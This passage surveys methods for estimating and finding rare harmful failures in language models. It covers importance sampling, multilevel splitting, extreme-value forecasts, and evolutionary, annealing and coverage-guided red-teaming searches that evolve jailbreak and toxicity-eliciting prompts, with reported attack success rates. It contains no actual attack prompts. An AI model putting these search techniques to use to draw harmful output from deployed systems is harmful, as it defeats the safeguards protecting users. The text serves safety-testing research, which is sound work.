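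Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't require finding a failure. They recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each set of activations into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produced the target. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It did worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets. However, it might still work where a search would fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash can be calculated by treating the output as random.

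### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. If a failure is any prompt that scores above some final threshold, the tester sets lower thresholds leading up to it. The failure probability is the chance of passing the first threshold, times the chance that a prompt that passed the first also passes the second, and so on. With five levels, each with a probability of 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

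The procedure begins with, say, 1,000 random prompts from the distribution of interest. The tester sets the first threshold so that the 100 highest-scoring prompts pass, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. The algorithm then proposes small random changes to make the copies differ. It rejects any change that puts a prompt below the threshold, and accepts the others with a probability that depends on how common the old and new prompts are in the original distribution. After enough changes, the 1,000 prompts should resemble a random sample of all the prompts that pass the threshold. The tester then repeats the process with a higher threshold.

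Five levels take 5,000 prompts, not counting the extra changes. If the samples at each level were independent, the final estimate would typically be within about 21% of the true value. Random sampling would need about 2.2 million prompts to be equally precise, and 5,000 random prompts would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. Every changed prompt needs a new score, so ten changes per copy would bring the total for the five levels to about 41,000 queries.

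This closely resembles a genetic search without crossover, since both keep the best-scoring members of a population and vary them. The difference is the rule for accepting changes, which stops the population from drifting towards prompts that score well but hardly ever occur.

Splitting needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no judge leaves no intermediate thresholds to set. The changes must also be able to move prompts between regions. If all 100 survivors at the first level are about chemistry and small changes never lead to another subject, the estimate will leave out failures on other subjects. If the judge's scores vary from run to run, some prompts will pass a threshold by luck and the algorithm will copy them.

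Parulekar and Liu applied the method to the activations in the model's final layer instead of to text, since activations can be changed in small, continuous steps. The score was the amount by which the target token led or trailed the model's first choice. On the benchmark from Wu and Hilton, the estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, but their errors varied more across targets. Some estimates were far too low, mainly for inputs made of hexadecimal characters. This happened because the formula that Parulekar and Liu had fitted to represent normal activations didn't match their real distribution at the extremes, not because there were too few changes.

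Which method is better therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With about equal penalties for both, splitting was usually the most accurate. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, which a safety team might choose, recombining activations did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. All these results concern a single output token, which is much simpler to assess than whether a whole answer is harmful.

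### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

A model may pass 1,000 test prompts and still fail when users send a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the test prompts that came closest to failing. They use a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that show the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a prompt 99 times in 100, the elicitation probability is at most 1%, and a single run would probably miss the behaviour.

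Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests how the highest elicitation probability should grow with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's elicitation probability p to the score −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

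Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these two points, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. A straight line means −log p falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 3.07 at 10,000 and 2.05 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore an elicitation probability of about 13%.

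To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, the unwanted behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could read directly from the model being tested. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

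The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

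A more realistic test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 requests, and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This method takes far more computation than reading one probability from the model, since 1,000 test prompts require at least 100,000 responses.

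The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their requests to the model's replies. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of more extreme scores. If the model fails only in a language too rare to appear in the test, the forecast will be too low.

Testers of ordinary software have also begun to use extreme value theory. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies it to a fuzzer that looks for differences in a program's behaviour on similar inputs, and estimates the risk that further testing will find a larger difference than any found so far.

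### Which estimates could stop a genetic or annealing search

None of these studies tested a stopping rule for a genetic or annealing search on a language model. The fuzzing experiments used conventional programs, Wu and Hilton and their successors studied single tokens, and Jones and colleagues made their forecasts using requests that did not come from an optimiser. The analysis below applies their methods to such searches without experiments.

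Dividing the number of singletons in a single campaign by the number of prompts gives a poor estimate for deciding when to stop. The estimate is too low while the search is improving, which is when stopping would miss the most failures. Later, when the population has converged on variants of a few prompts, new failures become rare and the estimate falls, but only because the search has stopped exploring other prompts.

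A tester can check more directly whether a search has stopped finding new kinds of failure by freezing it. The search then generates several hundred new prompts from a fixed population and adds none of them to the parents. These prompts are independent draws from one distribution, so the share that reveals a new kind of failure estimates the chance of a discovery without adaptive bias. Lee and Böhme obtained their true values in a similar way. If 299 such prompts reveal nothing new, the chance that the next one would is below 1% with 95% confidence. For annealing, the tester would freeze the current prompt and the temperature, and generate changes to that prompt alone. In either case, finding nothing new is a reason to end this campaign and start another from different prompts, but it is weak evidence about what the next campaign would find.

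The most usable method for deciding when to stop the whole series treats each campaign as one sample, as the zero-failure bound does. The argument behind Good-Turing applies because independent campaigns could have come in any order. Suppose 20 campaigns find 31 failure clusters, nine of which appear in only one campaign each. If those nine came from three campaigns, the plain Good-Turing estimate is 9/20, or 0.45 new clusters expected from the next campaign. Counting the three campaigns instead of the nine clusters, as Lee and Böhme count runs, gives 3/20, an estimated 15% chance that the next campaign finds anything new.

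This rule requires many campaigns. With 20 campaigns, the smallest estimate above zero is 5%, and reaching 1% takes at least 100. Sorokin and colleagues allowed three hours for each search of a car assistant, so 100 campaigns of that length would take 300 hours. A team that checks the estimate after every campaign and stops the first time it falls below a limit will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. It can guard against this by fixing the number of campaigns in advance or by running a further batch to confirm the result.

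The campaign count measures how likely the search is to make another discovery, not how often users will meet a failure. Importance sampling could estimate how often users will meet one by weighting each test input x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in real use and q(x) is its probability under the search. The car-assistant search is unusually well suited to this because it chooses features before a language model writes the sentence. If the same model writes the sentences for both distributions, its probabilities cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the features. With 20 parents and known rules for selection, crossover and mutation, a computer could find the search's probability of producing a given combination of features by adding up all the ways of producing it. The tester would still need to know how often real drivers ask for each combination.

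Some combinations would have a tiny probability under the search and therefore a huge weight. Drawing one prompt in ten directly from p caps every weight at 10, because q(x) is then at least a tenth of p(x). The calculation is much harder for searches that rewrite whole prompts, because many parent prompts could lead to the same sentence and the tester would need the rewriting model's probability for each route.

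A tester can also estimate a failure rate from an annealing search by holding the temperature constant for long enough and taking p into account when accepting changes, as in Wu and Hilton's second method. While the temperature is still falling, the tester doesn't know which distribution the prompts come from. A tester using a genetic search can replace it with multilevel splitting for the same purpose, provided the judge gives graded scores. Both changes make the search slower to find a first failure, so a team that only wants to show that a failure exists has no reason to make them.

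Extreme-value forecasts are the least suitable for this purpose. The algorithm selected the search's best prompts, so a line fitted to their scores would describe the algorithm's progress and not the prompts that users will send. A team could instead make a forecast from a separate random sample and compare it with what the search finds. If the search's best prompt elicits the behaviour less often than the forecast for the worst of 100,000 random prompts, the search has not yet done as well as random sampling would, and it is too early to stop.

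## Experiments comparing search with random and combinatorial testing

A search takes more work to set up than a batch of random prompts, so it is worth using only if it finds more with the same budget. Experiments on language models have compared it with two simpler methods. Random testing draws each test ignoring earlier results. Combinatorial testing also ignores them, but chooses tests that together include certain combinations of features.

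### Covering combinations of features

If a tester describes prompts by eight features, such as subject, tone and spelling, and each feature has five possible values, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Sorokin and colleagues point out that running them all at five seconds per test would take more than 20 days.

*t-way coverage* is the share of all combinations of t feature values that appear in at least one test. For t = 2, there are 28 pairs of features with 25 value pairs each, or 700 in total. Each test includes 28 of them, so fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can cover all 700. For t = 4, there are 43,750 combinations, and covering them takes at least 625 tests.

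Combinatorial testing relies on failures depending on only a few features. If slang in a legal question always makes the model fail, any test set with full pairwise coverage will find that failure, but it may miss one that requires three particular values together. Thousands of different prompts could fit one combination, so it is doubtful that a language model would fail on all of them, and the test set may contain just one.

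*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to safety before anyone had compared it with evolutionary search. Its coverage matrix combines 14 harm categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques into 420 cells. A language model writes three prompts for each cell, or 1,260 in all. Filling every cell gives full three-way coverage. The tool also supports pairwise coverage, which would take only 84 prompts.

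They compared these prompts with 1,260 from a fixed dataset, spread evenly over the same categories. On five of the seven models, at least two of the tool's three versions found more than twice as many failures as the dataset. The best version found 22% more than the dataset on Llama 3 and 31% more on Vicuna. This is weak evidence about coverage, because the two sets were also written differently. The model that wrote the new prompts had seen examples that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, and one version could also search recent news.

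A cell can count as covered even when the tester knows very little about it. If a cell's three prompts are independent draws and all pass, the zero-failure formula still gives an upper bound of 63% on the cell's failure rate. With 15 prompts that all pass, the bound is 18%.

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, ran the tool on a pre-release model with both numbers of prompts. The tool's news-searching version found 15 failures that the researchers confirmed by hand with three prompts per cell, and 55 with 15 per cell. Coverage was 100% both times. The larger set was also two months newer, and 29 of its failures concerned controversial topics and politics, so the sets differed in more than size.

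The whole study used 10,080 prompts. OpenAI's interface rejected about 45% of them as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the testers counted these as safe. A cell would therefore count as covered even if the interface had blocked every prompt in it.

### Reading a comparison between randomised methods

Two campaigns with the same search usually find different numbers of failures because they start from different inputs and make different random changes, so one campaign per method can't show which method is better. Ugarte and colleagues report a single set of prompts for each version of their tool. The difference between the 56 failures found by one version on Llama 3 and the 59 found with the fixed dataset could therefore easily be chance.

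Researchers repeat each campaign and treat the result of each run as one data point. Corbo and colleagues follow guidelines published by Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand in 2011, which call for a significance test and a measure of effect size.

The *Mann–Whitney test* ranks the results of both methods together and checks whether one method's results tend to rank higher. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both methods had the same distribution of results. The *Vargha–Delaney effect size* is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign with method A beats one with method B, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. By convention, an effect is small from 0.56, medium from 0.64 and large from 0.71.

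Suppose three campaigns with method A find 12, 15 and 20 failures, and three with method B find 10, 14 and 16. A wins six of the nine pairings, so the effect size is 0.67, which is medium. But three campaigns each are too few to establish a difference between the methods, because even if A had won all nine pairings, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.10. With six campaigns each, winning every pairing would give a p-value of 0.002.

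Neither measure shows how many more failures a method finds. A method that always finds 101 failures has an effect size of 1 against one that always finds 100, so a useful report also gives the counts.

### An evolutionary search against three rivals

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin and colleagues made the broadest of the early comparisons. Alongside the car assistants, they tested six language models for safety, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5-Chat. Each request was described by eight features, including its harm category, politeness, slang, persuasion technique and any typos or filler words. The researchers ran six two-hour campaigns per method on each model.

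The search used NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several scores. It ranks candidates by dominance, where one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. It breaks ties in rank by choosing the candidates whose scores are farthest from their neighbours' scores. The safety tests had only one score, the judge's grade from 0 to 1, so ranking by dominance was the same as sorting by grade. The algorithm did not reward new kinds of failure, because the tie-break uses only the scores and ignores the subjects of the tests.

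The yes-or-no judge that picked out the failures afterwards had the same instructions as the one in *ASTRAL*, so that the results were comparable.

Sorokin and colleagues compared evolutionary search with random testing, a test set built for four-way coverage, and the coverage matrix from *ASTRAL*. The search found the most failures on all six models. The share of its tests that failed ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B, and averaged 2.2 times that of the best of the other methods. On the car assistants, the share ranged from 24% to 39%, and averaged 2.5 times the other methods' shares. They report that all these improvements were statistically significant, with large effect sizes.

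Coverage helped little. The matrix beat both random and four-way testing on only two of the six models, and on the other four the three methods performed about equally. The matrix used its own smaller set of features and had no access to current news, which may have hurt its performance. Four-way and random testing can be compared more directly because both used the same features as the search.

Random and combinatorial testing may have come out so close because random tests cover most of what a combinatorial method would guarantee. In the example with 390,625 combinations, 1,000 random tests are almost certain to include any given pair of values and have an 80% chance of including any given combination of four values. The guarantee matters more with very few tests, since 50 well-chosen tests could cover every pair of values, while 50 random tests would cover only about 87% of them.

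The size of the safety search space is unclear. Sorokin and colleagues report 5,600 combinations, but 5,600 is not a multiple of the 13 harm categories they describe. If the figure is roughly right, a full coverage matrix was feasible, although they call it infeasible. Their campaigns averaged about 1,000 tests, so six campaigns could have tried nearly every combination once.

### More failures but fewer kinds

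The table compares variety in the safety tests by the share of the pooled failure clusters that each method reached.

| Model | Evolutionary search | Random | Four-way | *ASTRAL* matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% | 90% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% | 88% | 65% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 91% | 91% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% | 91% | 78% |
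| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

Random testing reached more clusters than the evolutionary search on four of the six models and tied with it on GPT-4o. The search led only on GPT-5-Chat, by two percentage points. Sorokin and colleagues write that random and four-way testing "occasionally match coverage", and only on weaker models. That understates the result, especially since one of the four models on which random testing led is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

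A score-guided search can find more failures than random testing but fewer kinds of failure, because it concentrates its tests on prompts similar to those that scored well. Suppose a random prompt has a 10% chance of triggering one common kind of failure and a 0.3% chance of triggering each of nine rare kinds. A thousand random prompts would produce about 127 failures and, on average, between nine and ten of the ten kinds. Now suppose a search tests 100 random prompts, then 900 variants of prompts that triggered the common failure, and 60% of the variants trigger it again. The search would produce about 550 failures but, on average, between three and four kinds.

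Random prompts produce fewer failures on a resistant model, so there are fewer to spread over the clusters. The extra failures found by a search may therefore make up for its narrower focus, which may explain the result on GPT-5-Chat.

Sorokin and colleagues also sorted the failures of BMW's assistant into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years' experience testing such systems. Two types, misreading a venue's name and showing the driver technical text meant for the system, were new to the expert. The researchers suggest that their search is especially good at finding failures that the other methods would miss. But the other methods also found both of these types, accounting for 17% of the failures of the first type and 40% of those of the second.

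In the follow-up study, Sorokin and colleagues made variety an explicit goal. The new search favours requests far from its archived failures and regularly replaces part of the population with new combinations of features. One version chooses the replacements at random, while another draws several candidates for each place and keeps the one farthest from the archive. Across 18 test configurations and more than a million tests, the diversified searches found fewer failures than the original search but covered more kinds of failure on all five systems. The version that kept the farthest candidate best balanced the number of failures with their variety.

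The follow-up also measured variety differently. For each comparison, the researchers took the smallest number of failures that any method had found and drew that many at random from every method's failures. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results, so that a method wouldn't score higher just because it found more failures. The table above instead shows how many kinds of failure each method exposed in two hours. A method that finds ten very different failures could score higher on equal samples than one that finds 500 failures of 30 kinds, so a team deciding how to use two hours of testing also needs the full count of kinds.

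### What a level failure ratio shows

In a random campaign, the failure ratio settles near the model's failure rate for random prompts, however many kinds of failure the campaign has missed. If that rate is 10%, the ratio after 1,000 tests will usually lie between 8% and 12% and will change little with more tests. Sorokin and colleagues concluded that their budget was sufficient because the failure ratio had levelled off. By the same reasoning, the random campaigns also had a sufficient budget, even though they found far fewer failures than the search.

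The ratio also responds slowly because it averages over the whole campaign. If 27% of the first 900 tests fail and none of the last 100 do, the ratio falls only from 27% to 24.3%. On a chart, that could look like a level line even though the search had stopped finding failures.

The diversity results are direct evidence against the conclusion. On DeepSeek-V3, the evolutionary search's ratio was level, but random testing reached ten percentage points more of the failure clusters in the same two hours. The search had therefore missed kinds of failure that an unguided method could find. A curve of the number of clusters reached would be a better guide than the ratio, though it could also be level because the search was stuck in one region.

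### Evolving prompts that draw toxic replies

EvoTox, the one-parent search that Corbo and colleagues built, starts from a question in a dataset of potentially harmful questions. In each generation, a second language model writes five rephrasings of the current parent, each aimed at a different type of offensive content. If all five score below the parent, the parent stays. A campaign runs for ten generations, or 50 tests.

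Perspective, a classifier from Google, rates each reply from 0 to 1 in six categories of toxicity, and the search uses the highest rating as its fitness score. To promote diversity, some versions also clamp the score by halving any value above 0.35. A reply rated 0.60 then counts as 0.30 and loses to one rated 0.34. This pushes the search away from prompts that are already fairly successful, in the hope of finding better ones elsewhere.

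The experiments used five models. Four were systems under test, ranging from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3, and the fifth, an uncensored version of Vicuna, only wrote prompts. The researchers repeated each campaign 100 times and compared the highest toxicity scores. The baselines were random questions from the same dataset, two published sets of harmful requests, a collection of known jailbreaks and an automated jailbreak method. Against every baseline, the effect size was above 0.9. In some comparisons, a known jailbreak still produced the highest single score, which is possible because the effect size describes a typical campaign and not the worst reply that any method produced.

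Part of the advantage may come from the rephrasing rather than the search. The second model steers prompts towards offensive content when it rephrases them, but the random questions are not rephrased this way. The study has no control that rephrases prompts in the same way but ignores the scores, which would separate the two effects. The comparison in *STELLAR* is stronger in this respect because the same model wrote the prompts for both the random tests and the search.

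Writing new prompts added 22% to the running time on Mistral, 27% on Llama 3 and 35% on Vicuna. That extra time would allow random testing to run roughly a quarter to a third more prompts, which is unlikely to close such a large gap.

In nearly all pairings of models, typical results from the clamped version did not differ significantly from those of the plain one. The clamped version reached the highest peak in 54% of cases, compared with 9% for the plain version and 36% for a version that told the prompt writer the last score but did not clamp. The researchers compared how toxic the replies were but not how varied they were, so the experiment does not show whether clamping increased diversity.

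Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists also rated a sample of replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5. Human raters therefore also saw the increase in toxicity that the classifier measured. The ratings don't show how the search compares with random testing, because the raters saw no replies from the random campaigns.

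### Spreading tests out and selecting them by search

*Adaptive random testing* varies its inputs without using a fitness function. It draws several candidate inputs and runs the one farthest from all inputs already tried. The method assumes that failures lie in contiguous regions, so an input far from earlier passes is more likely to fail than one close to them.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tried adaptive testing on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's data. The tasks had known answers, so no judge was necessary. They scored each testing order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared, with a random order scoring about 50. They measured the distance between texts by compression, treating two texts as close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone.

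This raised the score by 7.24% on average, or about 3.6 points. The largest gain was 34.3 points, on a task about following directions, but the method did worse than a random order on 17 of the 46 templates. Two other distances, one based on short sequences and one on meaning, gave no significant improvement. The benefit thus depends on whether the distance matches the way a task fails, and testers rarely know beforehand how a task will fail.

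Measuring distance only from inputs that had passed raised the score by a further 0.96% on average and allowed the method to return to regions where it had already found failures. Yoon and colleagues argue that several similar failures can help a developer recognise a pattern, but the change could be a disadvantage for a tester who wants to cover many kinds of failure.

In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) used search to choose tests rather than write them. A *metamorphic relation* specifies how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, adding a few typos to a positive product review shouldn't make the model call it negative. The tester can check this without knowing the right answer. They searched 240 such relations for small groups that exposed many failures while using few tokens.

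The researchers compared four genetic algorithms with random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, using 30 repetitions. To limit false positives from making many comparisons, they required p-values below 0.005, a tenth of the usual threshold. All four algorithms beat random search by that standard, with medium or large effect sizes. The comparison was somewhat unfair to random search because, in the published pseudocode, random search keeps the group with the highest failure rate and ignores cost, whereas the final comparison counts both.

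The MOEA/D algorithm achieved the best scores, but it took about three times as long as the others on one task and nearly ten times as long on the other. A plain genetic algorithm with a single combined score did nearly as well. The ranking could therefore change if each algorithm ran for the same amount of time instead of the same number of iterations. Each repetition also used about 3.5 million tokens, so selecting relations this way is worthwhile only if the team reuses the chosen group often enough.

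### Simulated annealing and stronger searches

None of these studies included simulated annealing. The closest comparison is in *A Hierarchical Framework for Measuring Scientific Paper Innovation via Large Language Models* (2025), which tuned prompts for rating how innovative research papers are. The genetic algorithm reached a lower error in fewer iterations than random search, and the paper also favors it over annealing. But the genetic algorithm evaluated 50 prompt combinations (ten in each of five iterations), while annealing and random search evaluated ten each (one per iteration). The error also fluctuated because each iteration used a different batch of 20 papers. The experiment therefore can't show which algorithm is better with equal budgets, let alone which is better at finding failures.

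A fair comparison would use the same prompt writer, judge and number of queries for annealing, genetic search and random testing, and would repeat each campaign many times. Until someone runs such a comparison, testers have no experimental basis for treating a null result from annealing as stronger or weaker evidence than one from genetic search.

Search strength can make a large difference even when the budget is fixed. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Red-TTT* that, with 120 attempts per target behaviour, continuing to train the search's prompt-writing model during the campaign raised the average attack success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%.

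The weaker search therefore found nothing for 44.1% of the targets. The stronger search's overall success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher, so it must have elicited the behaviour for at least 37% of these targets with the same number of attempts. An even stronger search might succeed on some of the rest, so the remaining null results do not prove safety either. A report that "120 attempts found nothing" is hard to interpret unless it also includes the search method and its success rate on comparable targets.

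## Experiments on coverage inside programs and neural networks

A search that finds no failures may have tested only a small part of the system. Testers of ordinary software check for this by measuring how much of the code their tests ran, and since 2017 researchers have tried to measure something similar inside neural networks. Such a measurement could help testers decide when to stop, but only if tests with higher internal coverage find more failures.

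### Code coverage and the number of tests

Large test suites run more code than small ones and also catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection could rise together even if coverage made no difference. To separate the effect of coverage from that of size, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the tests developers had written for five Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They made 1,000 suites of each size, with sizes starting at 3, 10, 30 and 100 tests. For each suite, they measured three kinds of code coverage and the share of artificial faults it caught.

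They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the suites in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. When suites of all sizes were pooled, the correlation between coverage and the share of faults caught was between 0.79 and 0.95 on every system. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, and usually low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

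Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple statement coverage. One of them, similar to the kind that aviation rules require for the most critical flight software, ranked the test suites almost exactly as statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers not to use a coverage percentage as a quality target. However, their suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a link between coverage and fault detection only at those levels.

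Holmes also co-wrote a reply six years later, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argued that holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation, because size and coverage are so closely linked. For example, if every test of a program covers exactly one new branch, all suites of 30 tests have the same coverage. No correlation can then appear among them, even if covering more branches is the whole reason that larger suites catch more faults.

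They also objected to studies that record only whether a suite caught one fault. A yes-or-no result can't correlate perfectly with a score that varies continuously. If 90% of suites catch the fault, the highest possible correlation is about 0.58, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate. This objection applies less to the 2014 study, which measured the share of many artificial faults that each suite caught.

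Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults in Java programs. They drew developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it covered something new. On average, the resulting sets caught more faults than random sets of the same size. Once the tests had covered everything they could, the best results came from adding tests that caught artificial faults. Even complete coverage did not guarantee that a set would catch a fault. When the researchers removed tests from a set that caught a fault, while keeping its coverage the same, the set became substantially less likely to catch that fault.

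Coverage is therefore more useful for choosing the next test than for deciding when to stop. It is most reliable for showing what the tests have missed, because they can't find a fault in code they never ran. Almost any prompt runs nearly all of a language model's code, so researchers have looked for other internal parts that a test might leave unused.

### Counting active neurons

A neuron is a unit in a network that computes one number, its activation, from the outputs of earlier units. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with their testing tool DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

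neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

As an example, take a tiny network that should output the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, neither of them negative. It has three neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = max(0, a + b − 1).

The network's output is their sum. The table uses a threshold of 0.

| Test (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Correct answer | Coverage so far |
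|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3/3 |

The first three tests pass and reach 100% coverage, so the fourth adds none, even though it exposes a fault. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold t. With t = 1, the first three tests would cover nothing, since no activation exceeds 1.

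Later criteria divide the network's behaviour more finely:

- *k-multisection coverage* splits the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- *Boundary coverage* counts activations outside that range, and *strong activation coverage* counts only those above it.
- *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
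- *NLC* measures how the neurons in a layer vary together, and *causal coverage* looks for influences of neurons in one layer on neurons in the next.

Dividing each neuron's range more finely can help. Suppose each neuron in the example ranged from 0 to 4 in training, and the tester splits this range at 2. The first three tests reach only the lower section of each neuron, so they cover three of the six sections. The test (2, 0) takes h₁ into its upper section and raises coverage to four of six, so a search for new coverage would keep this failing input. The finer division works here because the fault appears when activations are high.

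Researchers first tried these criteria mainly on networks that classify images, and criticism soon followed. In 2019 Dong and colleagues reported limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and Li and colleagues warned that structural criteria for neural networks could be misleading. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure.

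### Ordinary prompts and jailbreaks

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five of the criteria on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 prompts of a single kind in each test. In the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, 500 paraphrases of the ordinary questions raised neuron coverage by 3.16% on average, while 500 jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.23%. In the models' other main layers, the jailbreak prompts raised it by only 2.96%.

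The increase may reflect the prompts' unusual wording more than their danger. It was largest, at 24%, in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates in jailbreak prompts may explain why models without safety training showed the effect. They didn't add 500 new ordinary questions for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much coverage any unfamiliar material would have added.

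### Failing inputs add little coverage

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a better control. The experiment covered six language models of up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama, on four classification tasks and two generation tasks. It used seven criteria: neuron, k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and causal coverage, and two versions of NLC. Varying the thresholds and section counts gave 11 configurations, and applying each to three models or types of model gave 33 settings.

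For prompts with many tokens, they averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens, which can hide brief activity. A neuron with an activation of 5 on one token and 0 on the other 99 averages 0.05, which is below all the thresholds they used.

The first of their four questions was whether failing inputs add more coverage than other new inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspelling a word. The model still classified one set of 5,000 changed texts correctly (the noisy inputs) and misclassified another set of 5,000 (the failing inputs). They added each set to the originals and compared the coverage.

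Failing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones. The totals in the same section of the paper give a difference of 0.28 percentage points per setting, and its table of individual results gives 0.23, but all three figures support the same conclusion. Averaged over the three types of model, noisy inputs raised strong activation coverage by 20.6 percentage points and failing inputs raised it by 21.2, so nearly all the increase came from adding new text, whether or not the model got it wrong. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so failures may have a real effect on the activations, but it is too small to help a tester find them.

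They next tested whether coverage reflects how varied the inputs are. They compared 5,000 different texts with a set of the same size made by slightly altering a small sample of those texts, and with a larger set made the same way. Coverage should be highest for the different texts, lower for the larger altered set and lowest for the smaller one. It followed this order in 26 of the 33 settings on classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on generation tasks. Most exceptions involved NLC or low thresholds. For BERT at the lowest threshold, all three sets reached 100%, so coverage could not distinguish them.

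The third question was how the balance between categories affects coverage. Coverage should rise a little when a tester doubles the number of texts from one category, and more when the additional texts come from a second category. It did so in 30 of 33 settings. On Llama 2, for example, boundary coverage rose from 31.3% to 32.7% when the additional texts came from the same category, but to 45.0% when they came from another. Coverage thus responds to variety, although these comparisons were easy because the sets were very different.

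Finally, they tested coverage as a guide for search. A program generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 starting texts. In the guided versions, when a text raised coverage, the program kept it as a starting point for further changes.

| How the program chose parents | Failing inputs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes, no guidance | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
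| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three combined | 2,045 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain from guidance as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The results support the first figure, since 20.45% minus 15.89% is 4.56 percentage points, and no result matches the second. In relative terms, the combined guidance found 29% more failing inputs. Neuron coverage alone added 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

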